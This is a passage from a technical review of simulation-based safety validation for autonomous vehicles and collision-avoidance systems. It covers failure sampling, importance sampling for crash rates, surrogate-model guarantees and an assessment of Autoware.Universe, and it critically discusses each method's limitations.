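They also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred with one system but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Several came from the same starting position, so it is fairer to compare the number of distinct starting positions, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X was also safer in random simulations. Engineers can use the same technique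 to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

Researchers still use this formulation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets it out for maritime systems whose inner workings the tester cannot see.

### From one worst case to a distribution of failures

The most likely failure sequence may not belong to the most likely type of failure. Suppose a car can crash through one specific combination of disturbances with a probability of 10⁻⁶, or through any of 1,000 slightly different braking errors, each with a probability of 10⁻⁷. Adaptive stress testing would return the combination of disturbances, although braking errors cause 100 times as many crashes. To avoid this, an algorithm has to draw a representative sample of failures instead of searching for the most likely one.

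Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, treat the problem as one of statistical inference. Let *y* stand for the conditions that the designer cannot control, *p*₀(*y*) for their probability before any test, and *J*(*y*) for the cost of the resulting run, which is high when the system fails badly. They sample conditions with a weight proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) · e^*J*(*y*).

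Conditions that are one-tenth as probable but have a cost 3 units higher get e³/10 times the weight, or about twice as much. The sampler needs no stored training data. It starts from random conditions, proposes a small change and runs the simulator. It always accepts a change that raises the weight, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. Over many steps, it visits each kind of failure in proportion to its total weight. If engineers can differentiate the simulator, meaning compute how the cost responds to a small change in each input, the sampler can move towards failures more directly. The algorithm alternates between sampling failures and sampling design changes that would reduce their cost, so its predictions stay current as the design changes.

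Dawson and Fan checked the predictions by running each improved design on 100,000 random cases. With two earlier methods, the new designs for a drone formation and a power grid appeared to fix every predicted failure, but the random cases still included a long tail of failures. The Bayesian method predicted the worst-case costs accurately. However, its samples do not show how often each failure occurs, because the weight combines probability with severity and the designer chooses the units of cost. In the power-grid model, breaking a limit by 0.1 units adds 10 to the cost, which is enough to offset a 22,000-fold drop in probability. Dawson and Fan also note that the method finds only failures that the simulator models and requires a known probability distribution for the conditions.

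In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) aim for the true distribution of disturbances that cause a failure, with their natural relative frequencies preserved. They generate sequences of disturbances with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples and is better known for generating images.

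All of the network's training data come from the simulator. The first batch pairs disturbances drawn from the natural noise model with how far each resulting run stayed from failure. The network learns to produce disturbances for any requested distance from failure. The researchers then request disturbances closer to failure than before, simulate them to measure how close they come, add them to the data and retrain on the most dangerous runs. They repeat this until the distance threshold reaches failure, which takes at most 50,000 to 100,000 runs.

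They score the finished model in three ways. Density measures how closely the generated failures match common real ones, where "real" means found by brute-force random simulation. Coverage is the share of those real failures that have a generated one nearby. The failure rate is the share of generated disturbances that cause a failure. In a simulated moon landing, only one random run in 1.8 million failed, whereas 67% of the diffusion model's disturbances caused a failure, with a coverage of 0.88. Adaptive stress testing reached a failure rate of 91% but a coverage of only 0.03, because it kept producing variations of one failure. Its designers built it to do that, so its low coverage reflects a different goal from the diffusion model's.

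Researchers can measure coverage only where it is feasible to collect real failures by brute force. For the moon lander, collecting about 1,000 failures took two billion random runs, or 520 days of processor time. Researchers have to assume that the method works as well for rarer failures, since the training procedure does not guarantee it. The procedure uses the natural noise model only for the first batch and does not reweight later samples, so the match with the true distribution has been shown only experimentally, on five test problems.

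In that study, every run began from the same situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained models that take any starting positions and speeds for two cars at a crossroads and generate errors in what the driverless car perceives. The results varied widely with the direction the other car came from.

| Other car arrives from | Failures per million random runs | Failure rate of generated errors | Improvement | Coverage | Training time |
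|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 147,000-fold | 0.80 | 16 hours |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 430-fold | 0.43 | 31 hours |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 170-fold | 0.78 | 33 hours |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 6-fold | 0.90 | 90 hours |

The method helped most where failures were rarest, which is where engineers need it most. For a car from the north, 90 hours of training improved results only sixfold, and random simulation would have served almost as well. For a car from the west, the model missed more than half of the range of real failures. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of sensor noise to give a reasonable failure rate rather than measuring it on a real sensor, so the generated failures are likely under an assumed level of noise.

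Engineers with a large sample of simulated failures must still decide which ones to test on the real machine. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines many simulations with a few tests of the target system to choose the next scenario. The method favours realistic scenarios that extend the range of failures covered. In driving and robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing methods.

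### Learned maps of the failure region

Samples give examples of failure but don't show the boundaries between safe and unsafe conditions. Engineers can find those boundaries by analysing a surrogate model instead of the simulator. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) added a statistical guarantee to this approach. Li, Qin and colleagues tested LAV, a driving system based on neural networks, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In one scenario, a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and the parameters include its speed, its deceleration, the initial gap and the weather.

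A neural network *f* learns to predict the smallest distance between the car and the other road user during a run. The researchers compare it with the simulator on *K* random parameter settings and call the largest error *λ*. A theorem from optimisation then states that if

*K* ≥ (2/*ε*)(ln(1/*η*) + 1),

the error exceeds *λ* for at most a share *ε* of all settings, with confidence 1 − *η*. For *ε* = 1% and *η* = 0.1%, this requires 1,582 runs. Next, a verification program tries to prove that *f* − *λ* is at least 0.1 metres for every possible setting. If it succeeds, the car keeps that distance in at least 99% of settings, with 99.9% confidence.

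This guarantee covers one scenario in one simulator, for one version of the software and for settings drawn from the distribution that the researchers chose. It does not extend to real roads, and it would still hold if the car crashed in one emergency stop out of a hundred. Plain testing can support the same statement with less effort. Since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001, 688 random runs without a violation also show with 99.9% confidence that violations occur in at most 1% of settings. The surrogate's advantage is that it divides the settings into safe and potentially unsafe regions. In the map for a scenario where another car cuts in, for example, no combination of the two distance settings was safe unless the other car was also going fast enough.

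The verification succeeded in three of ten cases, but not all seven failures demonstrate a hazard. In one emergency-braking case, the surrogate's lowest predicted distance was 5.5 metres, but its margin of error was 6.9 metres, so the proof failed because the surrogate was imprecise. In other failed cases, the surrogate itself predicted a collision.

One of the three successes, a scenario where the car follows a pedestrian, also needs a qualification. At first *λ* was 13.4 metres, because in one of 3,000 runs the car stopped in the road for no reason. Li, Qin and colleagues reported this as a fault in LAV, discarded the run and retrained the surrogate, which reduced *λ* to 0.7 metres. The guarantee therefore applies to a car without that fault. Even with the run included, the safety measure could not have revealed the danger, because a car that stops unexpectedly ends up far from the pedestrian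 ahead and scores as very safe regardless of the traffic behind it.

Later work has extended such guarantees to systems that behave randomly, but the tasks are simple. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) includes a demonstration in CARLA in which a car must keep its speed between 20 and 60 km/h on a straight road.

Some failure regions are too irregular for decision trees and rules to capture well. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes random forests (groups of decision trees that vote) trained on automated tests of the Apollo driving software. For each encounter between vehicles, the forests used their distance, relative speed and time to collision, which is the seconds left before impact if both keep their present motion. In all but one scenario, the forests identified 64% to 86% of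 the encounters that led to failures. However, 59% to 88% of their warnings were false. Some failures began with more than 30 seconds to collision, so no simple threshold on that measure could have caught them.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports experiments with eight autopilots showing that a system that passes a hard test will not necessarily pass easier ones, as engineers often assume it will. If a car can fail an easy case after passing a hard one, the failure region has gaps and isolated pockets, and a few rules will not describe it well. Searches guided by miss distance face the same difficulty, because a run that comes closer to an accident does not always lead the search towards one.

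### Failures that reveal no fault

A search that is scored on the failures it causes will also find spurious ones, which don't reveal a fault in the system. Some come from inputs that could not occur in normal use, and others from situations that no system could have handled. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, give the example of an autopilot that fails to climb in a test that holds the aircraft's nose down.

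One program learns rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the test fails". It runs an initial set of tests, trains several surrogate models on the results and uses the most accurate one to predict the outcomes of new tests. If a prediction is too close to the line between pass and fail, the program runs the actual simulation. It then fits the rules to all the results. Across 16 test problems, the rules classified 83% of new random tests correctly. Their failure predictions were correct 72% of the time, compared with 57% for rules learned from random tests alone.

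To find spurious failures, the researchers selected rules whose conditions always led to failure in the data and compared them with outside knowledge. One rule predicted that the aircraft would miss its target altitude if the pilot kept the nose well down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. The researchers confirmed from the aircraft's handbook that nobody should expect it to climb in those conditions. The handbook explained 47 of the 56 autopilot rules this way, and the remaining nine could describe either spurious failures or real faults. For a system that manages network traffic, an expert with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules and said he could not have worked out one of them himself.

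The human check is essential because a serious fault that always causes a failure produces the same kind of rule as an impossible demand. Jodat and colleagues also warn against judging a search by the number of failures it finds, because slight variations of one test can produce many failures with the same cause.

Adaptive stress testing is less strict about spurious failures. It gives improbable disturbances a low score but still returns them if it finds nothing better, which is how sudden dives appeared among the ACAS X results. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules instead. It trains an adversary to drive a second car on a simulated two-lane motorway and rewards it only for collisions that the car under test should have avoided. The program discards a crash if the adversary cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the car under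 test from behind.

The definition of a safe distance determines who gets the blame. When the adversary is in front, the formula is

(*v*_f² − *v*_l²)/(2*a*) + *v*_f *τ* + 5 metres,

where *v*_f and *v*_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, *a* is their maximum braking of 5 m/s², and *τ* is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the car under test is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the adversary cuts in at 20 m/s, the gap must be at least 32.5 metres. If both are travelling at 25 m/s, 10 metres is enough. With a human reaction time of one second, the same formula would require 30 metres. The rules therefore hold the software responsible for some crashes that a human driver could hardly have prevented, which is reasonable only if the software really does react that fast.

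The filter changed which search methods did well. An adversary rewarded for every collision found fewer valid failures than a simpler algorithm that planned all its moves in advance. When rewarded only for valid collisions, the adversary found more than the simpler algorithm. Humeniuk and colleagues then replayed the adversary's successful moves from different starting positions and speeds, and found 60% to 70% more valid failures. They grouped about 200 distinct failures for each of two driving systems into about 12 patterns, such as a cut-in followed by braking, which an engineer can review one by one.

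### Learning when to inject a fault

The adversary can choose faults as well as manoeuvres and gusts. Engineers add events such as a frozen camera image, a lost message or a late brake command to the list of disturbances and give each a probability. The algorithm learns which fault to inject and when. A fault with a probability of one in 1,000 lowers the score by 6.9 and two such faults lower it by 13.8, so the search will use a second fault only if causing an accident with the first alone would require other disturbances that are even less likely. This adds timing to the York method's rules. A camera that freezes for half a second on an empty road does no harm, but it may cause a collision if a pedestrian steps out at that moment. The trained adversary is a kind of accident model, because it links each situation to the fault most likely to turn it into an accident.

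This use of the method makes it harder to filter out spurious failures. A broken sensor may produce an input that is impossible when everything works, and Jodat and colleagues accept that systems need safeguards against such inputs. Engineers therefore have to decide whether the analysis covers faulty equipment before they discard a failure as unrealistic.

Searching for likely failures also makes the choice of probabilities more important. When Delecki and colleagues examined the sensor errors that made their moon lander miss its landing pad, they found two main patterns, both constant offsets in the position and orientation readings that made the craft drift. Their noise model draws the errors from bell curves centred on zero. If the errors at each of the 200 steps are independent, an offset of half a standard deviation that lasts for the whole landing lowers the log-probability by 25,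 which makes it about 10¹¹ times less likely than a landing without errors. Yet a single badly calibrated sensor, which is an ordinary fault, would produce the same offset. An engineer who included miscalibration as one disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000 would move this failure from the bottom of a ranking by likelihood to near the top.

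## The case for measuring accident rates in simulation

A search for likely failures helps engineers find problems to fix, but it does not show regulators how often the finished vehicle will crash. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can show that driverless cars are a net benefit to society without knowing that rate. A fixed list of test scenarios cannot supply it, because deep-learning software may respond differently each time and because a car can get into trouble through its own earlier choices, such as lingering in another driver's blind spot. They propose that independent testers measure an unbiased crash rate, meaning one that would be right on average over many repeated tests. Shuo Feng, who worked on the method with Henry Liu at the University of Michigan, says in a Tsinghua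 University research feature that manufacturers, governments and insurers will use such results to decide whether cars are ready.

The method has two layers. The lower layer is a naturalistic driving environment, simulated traffic whose behaviour matches recorded human driving. The upper layer makes some of that traffic dangerous at chosen moments, then corrects the crash count.

### Fitting simulated traffic to recorded driving

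Ordinary traffic simulators cannot measure crash rates because their designers wrote the driving rules to prevent crashes. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, a 2021 paper whose fitting method Liu and colleagues adopt, reports tests of a simple driving model over 400 metres per run. The model never crashed in the standard simulator SUMO, but in traffic fitted to recorded driving it had 276 accidents, or 5.5 for every 100,000 runs.

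To fit the traffic, engineers sort recordings of real driving by situation, such as a car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between them. For each situation *s*, they estimate the probability *P*(*u* | *s*) of every action *u*, such as braking or changing lanes. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), for example, the probabilities of free driving, following and cutting in come from two University of Michigan datasets, and every simulated driver draws a new action each tenth of a second. If each choice depends only on the current situation, the probability of a complete run *x* is

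*P*(*x*) = *P*(*s*₀) · *P*(*u*₀ | *s*₀) · *P*(*u*₁ | *s*₁) · …

Small errors in these probabilities can badly distort the crash rate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou et al., 2023) gives the example of a roundabout where simulated cars keep slightly different distances from each other than real cars do. The simulator then produces too few collisions and makes a driverless car look safer than it is.

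Yan and colleagues built NeuralNDE, an early attempt to simulate both everyday driving and crashes accurately. They trained a neural network on vehicle movements recorded by roadside sensors at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Because the recordings showed almost all safe driving, the network was inaccurate in dangerous situations and caused far too many crashes. They therefore added a second network to correct most of the manoeuvres that would have led to a conflict, leaving a small share uncorrected. They set that share so that the rate and types of crashes matched real records, and checked the result over about 15,000 simulated hours.

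### Calibrating human errors

In the October 2026 version of the method, crashes arise from simulated human mistakes. Liu and colleagues start from a US study of crash causes, which attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep-related factors. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses lead to unscripted dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and failures to yield.

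The starting probabilities rarely produce the right mix of crashes, so a calibration step adjusts them. Let *A*ₖᵢ be the frequency of crash type *k* that error *i* causes at its starting probability, and let *I*ᵢ be the factor by which engineers multiply that probability. The predicted frequency of crash type *k* is

*R̂*ₖ = Σᵢ *A*ₖᵢ · *I*ᵢ.

An optimisation program chooses the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that minimise the total gap between the predicted and real frequencies.

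Suppose a simulation produces 60 rear-end crashes and 40 angle crashes, while real records show 50 of each. Inattention causes 50 of the simulated rear-end crashes and 10 of the angle crashes, and misjudgement causes the other 10 rear-end crashes and 30 angle crashes. Multiplying the number of inattention crashes by 0.71 and the number of misjudgement crashes by 1.43 gives 50 of each type.

This arithmetic assumes that crash rates are proportional to error rates. If an angle crash happens only when two drivers misjudge at once, raising the misjudgement rate by 43% doubles these crashes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality "holds only locally", so they limit each factor, rerun the simulation and recalibrate until the results settle.

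Repetition deals with the curvature, but different combinations of errors can still produce the same crash statistics, particularly when there are more kinds of error than kinds of crash. The combination matters because a driverless car may cope well with a human driver who brakes late but poorly with one who runs a red light.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes crashes common in simulation and then gives each one less weight, which avoids the tens of millions of ordinary runs that measuring rare crashes would otherwise require.

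Let *I*(*x*) equal 1 if run *x* ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash probability in natural traffic is the sum over all possible runs,

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) · *I*(*x*).

Now take another distribution, *q*(*x*), in which crashes are frequent. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged, provided that *q*(*x*) is above zero for every run that can crash:

*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *I*(*x*).

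This is the average value of *W*(*x*) · *I*(*x*) over runs drawn from *q*, where the weight *W*(*x*) is *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). A tester who draws *n* runs from *q* can therefore estimate the crash probability as

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*xᵢ*) · *I*(*xᵢ*).

Suppose a crash has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, and the tester makes it happen in 1 run in 10. Each crash then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 runs there are about 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is about 9.5%. Plain simulation would need 1.1 million runs for the same precision.

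### Making traffic dangerous only at critical moments

The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its actions, so a tester cannot simply make every driver a little more aggressive. A 20-second encounter contains 200 decisions per driver. If each decision changes the weight by a factor of 1.1 in the same direction, the run's weight changes by a factor of almost 200 million, and a handful of runs will dominate the average.

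Liu and colleagues therefore alter the behavior of one vehicle at a time, and only when it could cause a crash. For each possible action of each nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the probability that a human would do it by the estimated chance that a crash would follow. The sum of these products is the vehicle's criticality. If every vehicle's criticality is zero, they all behave naturally. Otherwise, the vehicle with the highest criticality becomes the adversary, and the rest still behave naturally.

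The table gives an invented example for a car in the next lane. The new probabilities mix 90% natural behaviour with 10% behaviour chosen in proportion to criticality.

| Action | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.9990 | 0 | 0 | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| Cut in gently | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.000009 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Cut in sharply | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.000030 | 0.077 | 0.0013 |

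The sharp cut-in is now 770 times as common. The mixture needs its natural share, because without it the car would never stay in its lane and the test would miss any crash that began that way. Liu and colleagues describe such a weighted average, although their printed formula omits the natural term. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, Liu, Yan and colleagues multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000. They capped the result at 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere so that intersection crashes would not crowd out the other types.

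The Michigan group introduced the combination of natural and adversarial traffic in 2021. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to learn when and how the adversary should act. Training on all the data failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments, which were 99.3% of the total in one experiment, and joined up the rest. For a simple driving model on a two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash probability per run from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ before weighting. Plain simulation needed about 2,100 times as many runs as the weighted estimate to reach the required precision.

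Feng and colleagues checked the weighted rate against the rate from 234 million plain runs, and the two agreed. At a crash probability of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, however, those runs contain only about 37 crashes. The rate from those runs is therefore uncertain by roughly a third in either direction, so the comparison rules out a large bias in the weighted rate but not a moderate one.

### Crashes that the sampler never proposes

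Suppose the car in the earlier example can also crash in a second way, with a true probability of 2 in 10,000, and the tester's distribution never produces it. The true total is now 3 in 10,000, but the test still yields about 100 crashes of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.001, and an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is a third of the true value, yet its calculated error remains 9.5%. Extra runs would reduce the calculated error without correcting the estimate.

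One standard check is to average the weights of all the runs, since the result should be 1 if *q* covers everything that can happen. If *q* omits the second pathway, the expected average is 0.9998. Over 1,000 runs, the average varies randomly by about 0.01, so the check would not reveal the omission.

Proposing the second crash very rarely is hardly better. If it appears in 1 run in 100,000, its weight is 20. About 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 runs won't include it and will give a rate of 1 in 10,000. The remaining test will include it and give a rate of about 2 in 100, which is 67 times the true rate. These results average out to the true rate, so the estimator is unbiased, but a regulator who sees only one test will almost certainly see a rate that is too low.

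Feng and colleagues ran into this problem during training. When the network learned from crashes in the traffic it was currently generating, the number of crashes rose sharply, which looked like progress, but the weighted crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting training data with a separate, fixed policy that kept exploring.

The choice of critical moments carries a similar risk. Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If the software fails where a human would cope, the estimated chance is close to zero, so the sampler does not create that situation more often. The failure can still occur at its natural frequency as long as the traffic keeps its natural share, but a short test will probably miss it. The method therefore speeds up testing least for failures peculiar to software.

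Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, describe underestimation of rare failures as "extremely hard to detect". One safeguard they examine is to compute an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. The bound was 5.3 times their reference estimate in a scenario where one car cuts in and another tailgates, and 14 times the reference for a traffic-sign classifier. This is too loose for comparing two good designs. The bound is also valid only if making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. The experiments with eight autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* are evidence against assuming this for driving software, because cars passed hard tests and failed easier ones.

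Even a perfect sampler does not correct errors in the traffic model. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that the estimate has the same expected value as plain simulation in the naturalistic environment.

### The assessment of Autoware.Universe

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the full procedure to Autoware.Universe, open-source software for cars that drive themselves within set limits, in this case city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and dry weather. The assessment has two parts, the first similar to a driving test and the second to a long period of observation in traffic.

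The examination, called the Behavioral Competency Test, covers 14 skills. For each skill, the researchers fit the starting conditions to recorded driving. The cut-in test, for example, uses 11,701 real cut-ins. They grade cases by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, leave out trivial and impossible cases, and test the high-risk region most densely. The software attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides in any attempt. It passed 6 of the 14 skills.

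| Skill | Cases | Attempts ending in collision | 2026 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting into the lane, same direction | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% | Fail | Fail |
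| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail | Pass |
| Respond to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 2.8% | Fail | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail | Fail |
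| Pass a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

The eight failures differ greatly in severity. The left turn across traffic failed because of 7 collisions in 273 attempts, but most attempts involving a pedestrian away from a crosswalk ended in a collision. In one of these pedestrian cases, described as low-risk in the 2025 version, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away when the test began. The car braked only when it was very close to the pedestrian, and its deceleration never exceeded 2.5 m/s². None of the percentages is a road accident rate, because the researchers deliberately chose cases more difficult than those in normal traffic.

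Some of the passes also have drawbacks. Autoware overreacted to the cutting-in vehicle in 81% of attempts, and Liu and colleagues note that braking harder than other drivers expect can cause rear-end crashes. Certifying the skill from a pass also assumes that a car that handles one case will handle similar ones. In their worked cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

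The crash rate comes from the observation in traffic, called the Driving Intelligence Test, which took place in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with six signalled intersections and three roundabouts. Before adding adversaries, the researchers measured 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, against 3.00 in Michigan records, although according to the 2025 version they had calibrated the drivers' errors on those same records. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic's density, speed and waiting times.

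Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on cloud servers. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The human rate is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often. It had head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions.

The researchers highlight three faults that emerged during the laps:

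- When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then stayed stuck. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.
- When Autoware had right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. This led to several crashes, especially in roundabouts.
- At a green light, it stopped for a car on the crossing road because its prediction software ignored the other driver's red light. The manual already listed this limitation, so the test rediscovered it.

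In Liu and colleagues' account, only the second fault led directly to crashes. The crash rate would not have revealed the other two, and according to the 2025 version, its calculation excluded runs in which the car got stuck. Excluding those runs could hide risk, because a car that stops for no reason in a roundabout is a hazard.

The largest omission is perception, because the researchers gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of simulated camera and laser data. The accident rate therefore includes errors in decisions and control but not in perception. Even so, the conclusion that Autoware is far less safe than a person is secure. If the estimate were ten times too high, the software would still crash 100 times as often as a human driver. For a car close to human performance, a bias by a factor of two could reverse the conclusion. Poor software is also the easiest to check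 by other means. At one crash every 332 miles, 33,000 miles of plain simulation would produce about 100 crashes without weighting.

The track tests were demonstrations. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a left-turning dummy car and a dummy child crossing the road, each mounted on a low robotic platform that the car could safely drive over. The car passed all ten cases. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

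Autoware drove a real Lincoln MKZ around Mcity among virtual cars, again with perception bypassed. The researchers observed several kinds of crash, as in the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. The researchers give no crash rate for the track, so the track tests support the simulation's predictions about which kinds of crash happen but not about how often they happen.

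The total of six passes is unchanged from the May 2025 version, but two results changed from fail to pass and two from pass to fail. The researchers also changed the number of cases for several skills, so these differences may not reflect changes in the software. They renamed the examination, which was called the Driver Licensing Test, and lowered the share of real crashes that its scenarios represent from 71.5% to 63.3%. The number of laps, the computing hours and the crash rate are the same in both versions, so the 2026 crash rate probably comes from the 2025 experiment and may not describe the current version of Autoware.

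### Sampling perception errors

Testers can put perception back into a simulation without rendering realistic images. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) ran an object detector trained on real street photographs and recorded which of 37,498 vehicles and other obstacles it found. They trained a small neural network to predict the probability of detection from an obstacle's type, position and orientation, and from how much of it was hidden. At each step of the simulation, this perception error model determines whether the car detects what is in front of it.

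Their test car follows another at 70 km/h and must stop when the car ahead brakes. It crashes only if the detector misses the car ahead many times in a row, which is extremely unlikely according to the model. They compared three ways of sampling the detector's errors.

| How often the detector fails in the test | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its natural rate | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
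| Half the time, at any distance | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| At a rate learned for each distance | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The learned sampler went through ten rounds of 100 runs before the final 100. In each round, it moved towards the errors that had brought the cars closest together. By the end, it left the detector almost unchanged at long range but made it fail more often at distances where a miss would prevent the car from stopping.

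The sampler that simulated failures half the time caused the most crashes, but its estimate was about 10²⁹ times lower than the learned sampler's. It is formally unbiased because it can produce any sequence of errors. But nearly all its crashes included failures at safe distances that weren't needed to cause the crash, which made these crashes so improbable that they had almost no weight in the estimate. The estimate was about 18,000 times higher after 1,000 runs than after 100, a sign that it had not settled. A high crash count therefore doesn't show that a sampler measures risk well.

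The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not a credible crash rate for a real car either. Innes and Ramamoorthy could not compute the true value, and their estimate varied considerably between repetitions. Their model leaves out false alarms, weather and time of day. It also draws each error independently given the distance and other inputs, but a real detector that misses an unusual lorry in one image will probably miss it in the next.

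### Risk profiles from simulated trips

Insurers need to know how risk varies between roads, but they have few claims involving driverless cars to learn from. In *Deriving Environmental Risk Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles From Simulated Trips* (2023), a project involving the insurance technology firm Humn.ai, Anih, Kolekar and colleagues trained a model on simulated trips instead. They ran two open-source systems in CARLA: OpenPilot, which assists a human driver, and Pylot, which is designed to drive alone. Each trip lasted 150 seconds, and the roads, traffic, weather and lighting varied.

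For every stretch of road, they added up three signs of danger: harsh acceleration or braking, the inverse of the time to collision, and the inverse of the headway, which is the time a car needs to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead. They then trained boosted decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, to predict this score from the conditions. Compared with always predicting the average, the trees reduced the squared error by 25% for OpenPilot and 52% for Pylot. Junctions mattered most for both systems, followed by the number of lanes for OpenPilot and the flow of traffic for Pylot. The firm plans to look up traffic and road data for a car's current position and score the road as the car drives.

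Weather and lighting had no effect on the score. Anih and colleagues attribute this to the simulated sensors, which were probably too perfect, rather than to the software's ability to handle rain and darkness. They also removed roads on which OpenPilot crashed even when the road was empty and conditions were clear, because drivers should not use it there. The profile therefore assumes that drivers respect the system's limits.

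The score ranks roads but does not give a probability of an accident, so an insurer could not use it to set a premium without real claims. Anih and colleagues tested their models on further simulated trips, but real crashes provide a stricter test. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) tests a risk predictor on crashes from the SHRP 2 study of instrumented cars and uses none of that study's data for training.

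## The case for building accident models from recorded crashes

A naturalistic driving environment has to produce crashes from ordinary traffic, but recordings of ordinary driving contain very little of what people do in the last seconds before a collision. Other researchers therefore start from real crashes and generate variations of them.

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* that simulated drivers fitted to ordinary driving cause few severe crashes, so when a safety system is tested among them, most of the crashes it is credited with preventing are minor. Developers also rarely check the details of their simulated crashes against real ones. Even after calibration like the Michigan group's, a simulation can produce the right share of rear-end crashes but the wrong impact speeds.

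Crash databases have the opposite bias. Many include a crash only if it injured someone or left a car undrivable, so a model fitted to them alone overestimates how severe crashes are. Wu and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of data.

### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

Researchers use recorded crashes mainly for counterfactual simulation, in which they replay a crash with one thing changed, such as the driver. The original crash is the baseline and the changed replay is the treatment. If the treatment ends safely, the change would have prevented the crash, provided everything else had stayed the same.

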